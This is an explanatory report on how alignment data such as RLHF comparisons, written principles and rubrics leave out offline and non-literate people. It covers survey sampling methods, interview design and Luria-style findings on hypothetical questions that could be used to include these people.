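# Eliciting the values of offline and non-literate people for AI alignment

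## Who is missing from alignment data, and how that data shapes a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from a huge body of text and then from human judgements about how they should behave. The second stage is the core of alignment, which means making a system act in line with people's preferences and values. Most of these judgements come from literate people who use the internet. About two billion people do not use the internet, and some 739 million young people and adults lack basic literacy.

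Researchers who want to hear from offline and non-literate people have to use interviews at home, phone calls with recorded questions, or group exercises in which villagers rank issues with seeds or stones. They then have to turn the answers into an alignment target, the description of good behaviour that developers train or test a system against. Survey teams in health, farming and economics have collected answers in these ways for decades, but mostly on questions unrelated to AI, so much of what anyone can say about using these methods for alignment is inference from other subjects.

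### From a person's judgement to a model's behaviour

Developers collect human judgements as comparisons between responses, written principles and scoring rubrics. Most large providers rely on comparisons, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data, which developers use to train a reward model. This second model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the human raters, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

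To get from picks to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If response A has the score rA and response B has the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training shifts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. If 60 per cent of comparisons favour A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

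The formula has no term for who chose, so each response gets a single score. Later training pushes the language model towards higher-scoring responses, and a 60:40 split among raters can therefore produce a model that gives the majority's answer nearly every time. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison does not record why a person chose, how strongly they felt, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good. Forty people who seriously object to response A count as much as forty who find B slightly better written.

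Constitutional AI, a method that one major developer uses, needs far fewer people because a model judges responses against a short list of written principles, which replaces many of the human comparisons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the list draws on the UN's declaration of human rights and the work of AI laboratories, and that one principle tells the model to choose the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience". People outside the West are therefore represented by a model's prediction of what would offend them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find only one more participatory version, and it included only US citizens.

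A rubric is a marking scheme for a particular kind of question. One for advice on a child's fever might award points for naming the danger signs and deduct points for recommending a medicine that no shop in the district sells. A person or another model marks each response. Developers mostly use rubrics to test finished models, as the Samiksha evaluation in India does with criteria from local communities, but they can also use the marks as a reward in training. A rubric, like a list of principles, can start from what people say aloud, whereas comparisons usually require each participant to read a lot of text.

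### How many people are offline, non-literate or without a phone

"Offline" here means not using the internet, whether or not the person has a phone. In its latest count, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet this year and that 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). Women are somewhat more likely to be offline than men (26 per cent against 21), and rural people are about twice as likely as urban people (37 per cent against 18). The largest gap is by income, with 93 per cent of people online in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries.

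ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use at 36 per cent in Africa, 70 per cent in the Arab States, 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific, and between 88 and 93 per cent in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States. These regional figures are a rough guide, and ITU has since revised its worldwide figure for 2025 slightly upwards.

These estimates are least reliable for low-income countries, which matter most here. That edition put the share of people online in those countries at 23 per cent, a few weeks after UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* had quoted 27 per cent, and the 2026 figure is 32 per cent. Revised estimates, and perhaps changes in which countries count as low-income, probably explain most of the swing, since people did not leave the internet and come back in such numbers.

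Lack of a signal explains little of the gap. ITU finds that 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so at most 3 percentage points of the 24 per cent who are offline can be out of range. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of the population, but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device, according to the mobile operators' association GSMA (allAfrica, *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers*, 2026). GSMA attributes the gap to the price of devices, limited digital skills and a shortage of local content. Its 28 per cent is lower than ITU's 36 per cent for Africa, probably partly because some people go online with someone else's phone or computer.

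"Non-literate" means unable to read and write a short simple statement in any language. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, counted 739 million non-literate young people and adults in 2024 in its factsheet for International Literacy Day the following year. It gave the same number in September 2026, as Haber's *UNESCO 60. yılda açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish news report, relates, and women make up 63 per cent of the total. That is roughly 466 million women and 273 million men. (An earlier UN figure, 754 million, still appears in UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*, with the same share of women.)

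Adult literacy is 88 per cent worldwide and 69 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). It exceeds 95 per cent in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in Europe and Northern America. Sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia each have 84 literate women for every 100 literate men. Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025), citing the UNESCO factsheet, reports that the literacy rate in Central and Southern Asia is 77 per cent and that ten countries are home to 441 million non-literate adults, about six in ten of the world's total.

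Most of these people did not take a literacy test. *Global literacy landscapes in the digital era* (2025) notes that the counts rely on people reporting their own literacy or someone else reporting it for them. A man who can sign his name and recognize a bus number may be counted as literate even if he can't follow a consent form or a paragraph from a chatbot. A text-based study would therefore likely exclude more than 739 million people.

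Phone ownership divides people differently from internet use or literacy. ITU reports that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, but only 57 per cent do in low-income countries. ITU's internet figure covers the whole population, while UNESCO's literacy figure starts at age fifteen, so subtracting one from the other does not give a meaningful number. Even if every non-literate adult were offline, more than 1.2 billion other offline people would either be able to read or be under fifteen. Some non-literate people are already online, since they can watch videos and send voice messages on a smartphone without having to spell.

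The distinctions matter to a researcher because each method of asking reaches some of these people and misses others:

| Who | What can reach them |
|---|---|
| Offline but literate, with a phone | Text messages and calls |
| Non-literate but online through a smartphone | Voice messages, calls, and apps that speak and listen |
| Non-literate and offline, with a basic phone | Live calls, or recorded questions with answers by keypad or voice |
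| No phone of their own | A visit, a village meeting, sometimes a borrowed phone |

Replacing an online form with a phone call adds the people in the first three rows but still misses those in the fourth, who make up more than four in ten people aged ten and over in low-income countries.

### How present efforts recruit

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, from late 2023, is the best-documented attempt to widen the pool of people who supply alignment data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. Each participant filled in a survey, which included writing in their own words how an AI should behave, and then held about six typed conversations with a selection from 21 language models. In the opening turn of each conversation, they read up to four responses and rated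 each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit a broad sample. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Because Prolific's workforce elsewhere is concentrated in Europe and Northern America, they set up 33 separate country studies with quotas to balance the regions. A country needed at least two eligible workers to get its own study, which suggests how thin the panel was in places. They acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated, and that it contains only English speakers. It also skews towards people familiar with language models. 84 per cent of participants had used one directly or through another product, and only 10 per cent were completely unfamiliar with them.

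Global Dialogues, a project of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is broader in language and geography. *Global Dialogues* starts from the complaint that decisions about AI "fall to a small percentage of those likely to be affected". About every two months in 2025, the project brought together 1,000 people from more than 70 countries. Prolific again supplied the participants. They used Remesh, an online platform where people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers while software translates between seven languages.

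*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study that Prolific published about its own client, explains the quotas. Prolific grouped countries into regions and matched each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population, so if 8.5 per cent of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5 per cent of the sample comes from there. Prolific also balanced the sample by sex and country where its panel was large, but accepted anyone from the region, first come, first served, where participants were hard to find.

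Banks calls the result "genuinely globally representative", but the vendor is wrong about that. The quota sets how many Southeast Asians take part, but not which ones. A random draw of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 240 who do not use the internet, and Global Dialogues cannot include any of them. About half of its participants said they used AI every day by choice, which may be accurate for people with a Prolific account but cannot be true of the quarter of the world that is offline.

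The laboratories' own consultations have the same limit. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked alternative responses to contentious prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the document. In a study published in 2026, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question about 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Because Anthropic drew its respondents from its own users, the study could not include anyone who had never used a chatbot.

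Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, whose analysis uses the PRISM answers, call better sampling "a relatively straightforward problem to solve" compared with deciding what a model should be aligned to. They may well be right about people an online panel can reach, since a recruiter can add another country or language. Reaching a woman who has no account or phone and cannot read is much less straightforward, and none of these projects was designed to do it.

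### Three kinds of survey error

Survey researchers have precise names for the ways in which a sample can mislead. A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which they draw respondents. Coverage error arises when some people could never have come up in that draw, as an offline farmer could never have come up in PRISM. Its size, for any yes-or-no question, follows from simple arithmetic:

coverage error = share left out × (average among those covered − average among those left out)

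In an invented example, 60 per cent of internet users prefer response A to response B, but only 10 per cent of offline people do. A perfect survey of internet users would put support for A at 60 per cent. Because 24 per cent of the world is offline, the true figure is 0.76 × 60 + 0.24 × 10, or 48 per cent. The 12-point error reverses the majority. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between A and B is +0.41 for internet users but −0.08 for the whole population, so a model that learned only from internet users would favour the response that most people like less.

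A disagreement of fifty points is very large, however. If the two groups differed by ten points, the worldwide figure would shift by only 2.4 points, and few developers would notice. In a low-income country, where 68 per cent of people are offline, the same difference would shift the national figure by nearly seven points. The harm from missing people is thus likely to be greater in models and products for particular countries than in any worldwide average.

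The effect of adding more people also depends on the subject, and may be small where people already agree. PRISM participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings for whether a model should reflect participants' own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Even where participants agreed on a value, they could mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what they had written about truthfulness, the only value that close to half of them asked for, and found that some wanted cited sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

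Non-response error arises when people who were sampled but did not answer differ from those who did. Of the 1,500 people who completed the PRISM survey, 1,396 went on to hold conversations with the models. If the 104 who stopped were slower typists or more wary of AI, the ratings lean towards faster typists or people keener on AI. This 7% loss is small compared with that in phone surveys in poor countries, where most calls may end without an interview.

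A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is delivered. A young wife may tell a visiting interviewer, with her mother-in-law in the room, that a husband should decide how the household spends its money. When a recorded voice asks her the same question over the phone, she may press the key for the opposite answer, and it isn't obvious which answer reflects her real view.

If only a few elderly rural women answer a survey, analysts can give each of their answers extra weight, on the assumption that the women who answered resemble those who did not. Weighting does much less to correct coverage error. Analysts can give extra weight to the elderly rural women on Prolific, but these women's opinions may have little in common with those of their neighbours who are not on it.

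### The case for asking, and a doubt about it

The main argument for including people missing from alignment data is that AI affects them whether or not they use it. A ministry that sorts benefit claims with a language model makes decisions about claimants who have never been online. A clinic may use a model to translate what a patient says, and a lender may use one to judge whether a farmer will repay a loan. These people cannot switch to another product or leave a bad review, so the developer never gets the usual commercial signals that its system is failing.

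Many offline and non-literate people will also become users soon. ITU's estimates imply that around 200 million people came online between 2025 and 2026. People who can speak to a system and hear its reply do not need to read to use it, and a growing number of people now use AI by voice. These new users will encounter models whose behaviour developers have already settled using other people's judgements.

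A serious objection is that people who have never used AI may have no preferences about it worth collecting. Choosing between two chatbot responses requires some idea of what chatbots are for and how they tend to go wrong. Even experienced users are poor judges of what they want. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities mattered to them in a language model, then had them choose between real responses. The qualities participants had named correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may account for some of this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale likewise treat the written answers in PRISM as "top of mind" views, which probably reflect what people had recently seen in the media and how familiar they were with AI.

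If that holds for a sample where five out of six people had already used the technology, the stated wishes of people who have never tried it could be even weaker evidence. A villager who hears two chatbot replies read aloud for the first time might choose the more polite one, or the one the interviewer seems to favour. A reward model would learn from that choice like any other.

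## Deciding what to ask people who may never have used AI

The value of recording a villager's choice between two chatbot replies depends on what the team wants it for. The team may want people to apply its own rules, tell it something it doesn't know, or decide a matter on its behalf. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and finds that developers rarely say which role they want their annotators (the people who judge a model's responses) to play.

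### What role the answers will play

Suppose a family shares one phone, and the wife uses a spoken health assistant on it to ask about contraceptive injections. That evening her husband asks the assistant what she wanted to know. Should it tell him?

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. For example, the company may already have a confidentiality rule and need local speakers only to say which replies break it. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75 per cent of the time counted against people who applied to be annotators.

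If designers treat the answers as evidence, the answers give them a reason to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as what happens to wives whose husbands find out, or about what the community believes. If designers treat the answers as authoritative, they are bound by them because of who gave them. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a "mini-legislature". The group has it only if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to let them decide, so a single annotator does not have it.

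| Role of the answers | A question about the couple | Whom to ask | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this reply break our privacy rule? | People trained to judge as the designers would | Treat it as error |
| Evidence about a fact | What happens to a wife here if her husband finds out? | People placed to know, such as wives and midwives | Look for the reason |
| Evidence about opinion | Would people here think it wrong to tell him? | A sample that mirrors the community | Report the split |
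| Authority | Should the assistant be allowed to tell him? | A random, representative group | Settle it by a rule fixed beforehand |

Standard statistics give a rough idea of how many people each role needs. A handful may be enough for extension, since the designers can check their work. An estimate of the share of a community that holds an opinion has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with a simple random sample of 100 people, and about 3 with 1,000. For facts about harm, variety matters more than proportions, because people in different positions see different harms. If one wife in twenty has suffered a particular harm, a team that interviews 60 wives chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one who has suffered it, though she may not mention it.

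Asking more people can also make the majority's answer less reliable. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when people judge independently whether something is true. If each of 25 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because a false rumour about injections has spread, the majority is right about 15 per cent of the time, and adding more people lowers that further.

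Some roles conflict. A team can't give villagers authority and also drop those who disagree with its staff. If it then announces that the community decided, it appears to hand over responsibility for any harm while keeping the power. Evidence and authority fit together better. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because jurors weigh the facts and partly because of how the court picked them.

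Coyne advises splitting a task into separate questions and choosing a role for respondents in each. The couple's case needs at least two questions, one about what happens to wives and one about what the assistant may do. The role of authority is harder to arrange, because in a random sample of married adults, husbands would have about half the votes on a matter whose burdens fall mainly on wives. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point and allows that some groups' votes may deserve extra weight. No survey method will settle how to weight the votes, and the team has to decide this before it starts interviewing.

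### Values and preferences

A preference ranks options, and a value is the standard behind the ranking, which a person would apply to other cases too. For example, a wife may prefer that an assistant not tell her husband about her medical questions. She may believe that anyone's medical questions are private, or she may care mostly about protecting wives from angry husbands. Both beliefs lead to the same choice here, but they would lead to different choices if the husband had asked about treatment for a sexually transmitted infection and his wife wanted to know. If a reward model is trained only on the first case, its training data doesn't show which belief should apply to the second.

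Alignment research often treats values and preferences as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment, most of them widely cited, against a list of questions. They report that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not identify which group of people the values belonged to.

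These percentages are less exact than they look. Smart and his co-authors report average agreement between readers of around 85 per cent, but the rates they list for each question average about 70. On whether a paper defined values at all, pairs of readers agreed 75 per cent of the time, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. They also chose their papers from those citing four well-known works on learning from human feedback, so the sample was likely to rely heavily on preferences. The broad finding still looks right. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also calls the definitions in this literature "diverse and often shallow".

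Asking people to name their values does not solve the problem, because they use the same word for different things, as PRISM participants did with truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that most of those who asked for it wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Some of those who said more wanted the AI to lay out all sides and let them draw their own conclusions. On vaccines, for example, that could produce quite a different answer from an instruction to follow the experts.

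Many participants also attached conditions, such as that a model should never sound human unless asked to. Some wishes conflicted. About 15 per cent of participants brought up whether an AI should seem human, and of these 57 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent against.

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had the same difficulty with the word "bias". They asked a group of MIT students and a group of professionals from India to talk to a history tutor built on a language model and label what they noticed in its replies. Both groups complained of bias, but the professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant the treatment of race and culture. If the researchers had only counted labels, they would have recorded agreement. So an interviewer who hears that the health assistant should be "respectful" needs to ask what a respectful assistant would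 do, and to whom.

### One matter asked in four ways

A team can ask about the couple by having respondents state a general principle, judge the case, rate recorded replies, or tell a story from their own lives.

To elicit a principle, the interviewer might ask, "What should a health assistant never do?" An answer such as "It should keep people's secrets" covers many situations and can go almost unchanged into a list of written principles. But the same person may also agree that a wife should hide nothing from her husband, and the two principles conflict in the case of the injections.

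People write much more useful principles when they know the danger well. *Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes groups that wrote constitutions for their own models. One constitution is for people returning from long prison terms. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what these people tell them, so the constitution requires the model to always put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer, which is precise enough to settle a case. Another group wanted its model to respect Nigeria's diverse cultural and religious norms, but that principle would not settle the husband's question.

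To get a verdict, the interviewer tells the story of the couple and asks whether the assistant should answer the husband. Respondents then have to decide between conflicting principles. The interviewer can change one detail, so that the wife asked about a child's fever or the husband pays for the phone, and see whether the verdict changes. Spoken choice tasks vary such details systematically. But each verdict covers only one case, and respondents fill in whatever the story leaves out, so two women may judge different cases because one imagines a gentle husband and the other a violent one.

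For a rating, the interviewer plays two recordings. In one the assistant says, "She asked about injections that prevent pregnancy." In the other it says, "I can't tell you what someone else asked me." This yields preference data in the form that developers already use. It can also bring out problems that nobody would notice in a summary of the case. A listener might point out that the husband would learn from the refusal that his wife has something to hide, and that it would be safer for the assistant to keep no record at all.

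However, ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 of them, with at least one error in 9 of the 12. In two cases the participant had picked the response with the most mistakes. Those participants could reread the text. Someone who hears each reply once, in an unfamiliar synthetic voice, is probably even less likely to catch an error and may be judging the voice rather than the answer.

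To elicit a story, the interviewer might say, "Tell me about a time when somebody kept a health matter private, or failed to." The respondent doesn't need to know what AI is. She might describe a midwife who lies to husbands, telling them their wives came about malaria. That would raise the question of whether the assistant should lie, which its designers may never have considered. But stories are hard to compare and slow to sort. Two people sorting the same sample of PRISM's short written answers reached an agreement score of only 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may also hold a midwife, who is a neighbour and can be shamed, to a different standard from a machine.

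The methods work best in sequence. The team can draw cases from the stories, turn the cases into scripts for the recordings, then draft principles from the verdicts and read the principles back to the people who gave the verdicts. If there is time for only one method, asking for verdicts with a follow-up "why?" is probably the best choice, because it produces a usable decision and some of the reasoning behind it.

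### Hypothetical questions and people without schooling

Respondents who judge an invented couple must accept a situation someone else made up and reason from it. The best-known evidence that this can go wrong comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's work in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, which he recounts in *The Making of Mind*. His team talked with villagers in tea houses and around campfires, often in small groups, and gradually introduced problems that resembled local riddles.

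In one problem, people heard that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then had to say what colour the bears there are. People with some education said white. Most of the non-literate peasants would not draw the conclusion. A 37-year-old villager said that he had only seen a black bear, that "we always speak only of what we see," and that someone who had been there should answer.

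Villagers did somewhat better with familiar topics. They grew cotton, and Luria's team told them that cotton needs heat and dry weather and that England is cold and damp. Some still refused to say whether it would grow in England. After a long discussion and a request to go by the interviewer's words alone, they reluctantly agreed that it would not. Luria also observed that these same people made "excellent judgments about facts of direct concern to them" and drew the conclusions that followed. But he believed that they had not acquired reasoning from stated premises as a general tool, and that social change and schooling produced it.

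Luria's comparison could not show which change mattered, because the people who reasoned from the stated premises had more schooling, were more likely to read, and in many cases had helped to run collective farms. The American psychologist Michael Cole also notes in his *Foreword* (1976) to the English edition that the campaign to collectivize farming was well under way at the time of the study. Peasants may have had good reason not to tell educated strangers that something was true if they hadn't seen it themselves, although nobody tested this explanation.

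The Vai of Liberia had invented a script for their own language, and many adults could read it without having gone to school. This let Scribner and Cole, in *Literacy without Schooling*, compare people who differed in literacy but not in education. Schooling affected how people did on reasoning problems like Luria's, but knowing the Vai script made little difference. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's research group, describes a wider pattern in which people without schooling are more likely to treat a hypothetical question as a question of fact.

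Even this habit of answering from experience depends on how the question is worded. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, gave problems with strange or false premises to non-literate adults who had never been to school and to adults with a little schooling. With a minimal introduction, both groups answered from experience, as Luria's peasants had. When the experimenters set the problems on a distant planet, both groups reasoned from the premises far more often. Evidently they could reason this way but needed a signal that the question was not about the real world.

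None of these studies asked about values, so their relevance to alignment is an inference. They suggest that school teaches a convention of taking the questioner's premises as given and adding nothing, and that surveys rely on this unstated convention. They do not show that non-literate people reason badly. A question that begins "Imagine you had an assistant that..." may get more refusals from people who never went to school, and discarding those refusals would exclude people the survey was meant to reach.

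They may also lose information. Luria's team tried to teach a non-literate peasant named Rakmat to pick the odd one out by describing three adults and a child, where the child was the intended answer. Rakmat objected that the boy must stay because he could run errands for the others and would learn from them. His answer failed the sorting task but showed what he thought children and adults owe one another.

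An interviewer can work with this habit by giving the couple names, saying plainly that it is a story, and setting it in a different village that resembles the respondent's. If the respondent says his answer depends on whether the husband beats his wife, she should record that condition and his verdict in each case. She should not keep pressing him, as Luria's team did, until he answers "from your words", because he would then be reporting what the premises imply, which may not be what he thinks is right.

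### Explaining AI without supplying the answers

A respondent also needs some idea of what the assistant is. Raman (2024), in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, an MIT thesis, argues that people who are unfamiliar with AI contribute less to decisions about it, and that the remedy is an introduction suited to their circumstances. But the introduction could also influence their opinions. The CALMA method, from the same work, addresses this risk by training participants on examples from an unrelated subject, so that they don't see "good" or "bad" examples of the kind of reply they will later judge.

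The training still mattered a great deal. CALMA's participants, who were students and professionals, at first labelled parts of the tutor's replies "summary" or "introduction". They began to name values only after the researchers improved the instructions. People who have never read an essay would need a different exercise, probably a spoken one.

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, has tried explaining an algorithm to people more like those this report is about. The charity uses machine learning on phone records to predict who is poorest. In 2024 it interviewed 67 recipients in Malawi and Kenya about how it explained this. The original explanation said phone companies record the length and time of calls, and that patterns in these records can indicate how much money a person lives on. Most recipients needed several long explanations before they understood.

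Over three days in Malawi, staff and a Berkeley researcher tried pictures, then pictures with a story, and finally a version that works by voice alone. In that version, John buys small amounts of airtime and rarely uses his phone, while Mary often makes long-distance calls, so the program might classify John as poorer. GiveDirectly reports that the stories worked better than the facts, but it gives no comprehension scores and did not assign people to versions at random, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

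A story that explains AI clearly can also influence people's answers. The story of John and Mary teaches listeners what kind of phone use the program associates with poverty, and GiveDirectly acknowledges that too much detail could help people cheat. In a study of values, a story in which the assistant betrays a wife would teach people what assistants do, but also that they should object. A safer introduction would use a different subject, such as advice on when to plant, and include one example of the assistant being helpful and one of it being wrong.

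*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three full-day workshops in Ocean View, a poor township of Cape Town. The researchers first asked, "What does AI mean to you?" to find out what people already believed. Local artists, who had been told nothing about AI, answered the same question with a dance, a rap and a painting. The researchers waited until after these answers to let participants try several chatbots and look at an automated farm that grows plants without soil.

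The results suggest that a demonstration can strongly steer what people design. The first workshop introduced chatbots and automated voices. In the last workshop, one group designed a chatbot for the community and the other an automated voice. A group shown a crop-disease camera in the first workshop might well have designed something else, though perhaps Ocean View did need these systems, since participants cared a lot about having one that spoke their dialect. Attendance also fell from 24 to 12, and all but one of the original participants had some experience with AI, so the method remains untested on people who have none.

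A field team could combine these approaches with little extra work. It would first ask what people have heard about machines that talk, then give a short introduction from another subject and have each person retell it in their own words to check that they understood. Giving a randomly chosen half of the respondents a different introduction would show how much the introduction affects their answers.

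### Whether non-users have preferences worth collecting

People who have never used a chatbot may well have no settled view of how long or how formal its replies should be. A developer who needs their view should let them use the system for a few weeks and then ask again. Coyne would leave much of this to the designers, since nobody else has a strong claim to decide a product's tone. Developers also shouldn't ask first-time listeners whether the assistant has the right dose of a medicine, but should ask someone who knows the correct dose.

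Most of what matters in the couple's case, though, is marriage, secrecy and harm, which respondents already know about. GiveDirectly's recipients struggled to understand its algorithm but had clear opinions about what it should be allowed to do. Most were less worried about their data reaching the government than about family members and neighbours learning how poor they were. Many feared that the system would miss people without phones, and some suggested using home visits as well. Some preferred the algorithm to village leaders, who they thought would choose unfairly. The charity admits that recipients' trust in it is harder to interpret, because they wanted to stay in its programs.

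PRISM offers some indirect support. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that familiarity with language models only occasionally predicted what people asked for, while education predicted it more consistently. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If that pattern extends to people with no schooling, leaving them out could distort an alignment target more than leaving out people who are new to AI. But the analysis was exploratory and all the participants could read and were online, so it gives a reason to ask non-literate people what they want but can't predict their answers.

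A harder version of the doubt applies to experienced users too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. A wife who says the assistant should tell her husband everything may believe it, or she may have given up expecting any privacy. An interviewer can ask for her reasons and what she would want for her daughter, but her answers won't always show which is true. If the designers set her view aside because they think she would want something else in a freer life, they may be right, but they should say that this is their own judgement.

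## Sampling people who are on no phone or internet list

A team needs a random sample to estimate what share of a district's residents would let the health assistant answer the husband. Nobody keeps a list of people who have neither a phone nor an internet account to draw it from, so survey organizations sample places instead. Most governments have divided their territory into small census areas. A team can pick areas at random, then homes within them, then one person in each home. This method, called area probability sampling, is meant to give every member of the population a known, nonzero chance of selection.

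The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) and Afrobarometer have both published their sampling procedures in detail. DHS measures health and family life in low- and middle-income countries, and Afrobarometer, a research network, asks people across Africa about politics and society. A team could use the same steps for any question, including questions about AI.

### From a census map to one person

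The team first sorts the census areas into strata, usually the urban and rural parts of each region, and divides the sample among them in proportion to their adult populations. The standard design in Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) is 1,200 interviews in 150 areas, eight in each. If 4 per cent of a country's adults live in the rural part of one province, six of the 150 areas come from there, so a remote region can't be left out by chance.

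Within each stratum, larger areas have a larger chance of selection. In an example from Nutrition International's *Examples of cluster selection using probability proportional to size*, a team wants 30 clusters from a list of places with 24,940 people in total. Dividing 24,940 by 30 gives an interval of 831. The team picks a random number up to 831, here 710, then counts down the list and selects the places that contain the 710th person, the 1,541st, the 2,372nd and so on. A village of 400 has a 48 per cent chance of selection, and a town of 1,662 is certain to be selected twice.

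This favours large places, but the team cancels the advantage by interviewing the same number of households in each:

chance for one household = (a × Mᵢ / M) × (b / Mᵢ) = a × b / M

Here a is the number of areas drawn, Mᵢ the number of households in the area, M the number in the whole stratum, and b the number of households interviewed per area. Mᵢ cancels, so every household in the stratum has the same chance of being selected. If the number of households in an area has doubled since the census, each household there has only half that chance, and the analyst has to correct for it later.

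DHS and Afrobarometer differ most in how they choose homes. Under ICF International's *Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012), the guide for DHS, staff visit each area before the survey, map it and list every household. The central office then picks 20 to 30 of those households. Where Afrobarometer has no household list, its supervisor lays numbered rulers along two edges of a map and draws a pair of random numbers to fix a starting point. From there, one interviewer walks towards the sun, one walks away from it, and two walk at right angles to that line. Each interviewer stops at the fifth house and, after that interview, counts off ten more houses to find the next one.

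ICF International rejects such random walks because some homes may have no chance of selection, a supervisor can't repeat the walk to check it, and interviewers tend to end up with whoever is easiest to find. Since a hut behind a field is easy to walk past, these are good reasons to pay for a listing if the study is meant to reach people others have missed.

Afrobarometer's interviewers alternate between interviewing men and women. At each home, they enter the first names of all the adults of the required sex into a tablet, which picks one at random. A woman who lives with three other women is therefore a quarter as likely to be picked as a woman who is the only one in her home. For most topics, DHS interviews every woman aged 15 to 49 in the household, but it selects only one for its questions on domestic violence.

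If the selected woman is out, DHS interviewers must return at least twice, on different days and at different times, and may never interview a neighbour instead. This keeps a team in each area for two or three days. Afrobarometer asks for one return visit, later the same day, and then lets the interviewer try the next house. With 16 interviewers and four supervisors, it can finish 1,200 interviews in about three weeks, but it will often replace a woman who works in distant fields until dark with someone who stays at home.

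### People the procedure still misses

Sampling rules exclude some people. Afrobarometer interviews only citizens aged 18 or over, which leaves out most refugees from other countries, and it skips prisons, hospitals, student dormitories and areas of armed conflict. People displaced within their own country are still citizens, but a census taken before they fled will have counted them in villages that may now be empty. DHS staff number a home only if its occupants are there or neighbours expect them back before the survey, so a herding family that is away with its animals for the season cannot be selected.

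A household survey can miss a maid who lives with her employer. Afrobarometer defines a household as people who eat from the same pot, but leaves out domestic workers even if they eat from it. The maid doesn't count as part of her own family's household either, because she lives elsewhere for work.

Surveys also exclude some people because of their language. Afrobarometer advises its partners to prepare no more than six translations and forbids interviewers to translate on the spot. When a selected person speaks none of the survey's languages, the interviewer moves on to another household. Many of the people excluded this way have probably never been to school, where they might have learned a national language.

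The list of names also depends on who answers the door. A father can leave out a disabled son or a new daughter-in-law, and the interviewer may never find out. ICF International warns that some interviewers record a woman of 15 as 14, or one of 49 as 50, to put her outside the age range and have one fewer interview to do. It suggests comparing the numbers of women on either side of each limit, and a team studying values could run the same check at its own age limits.

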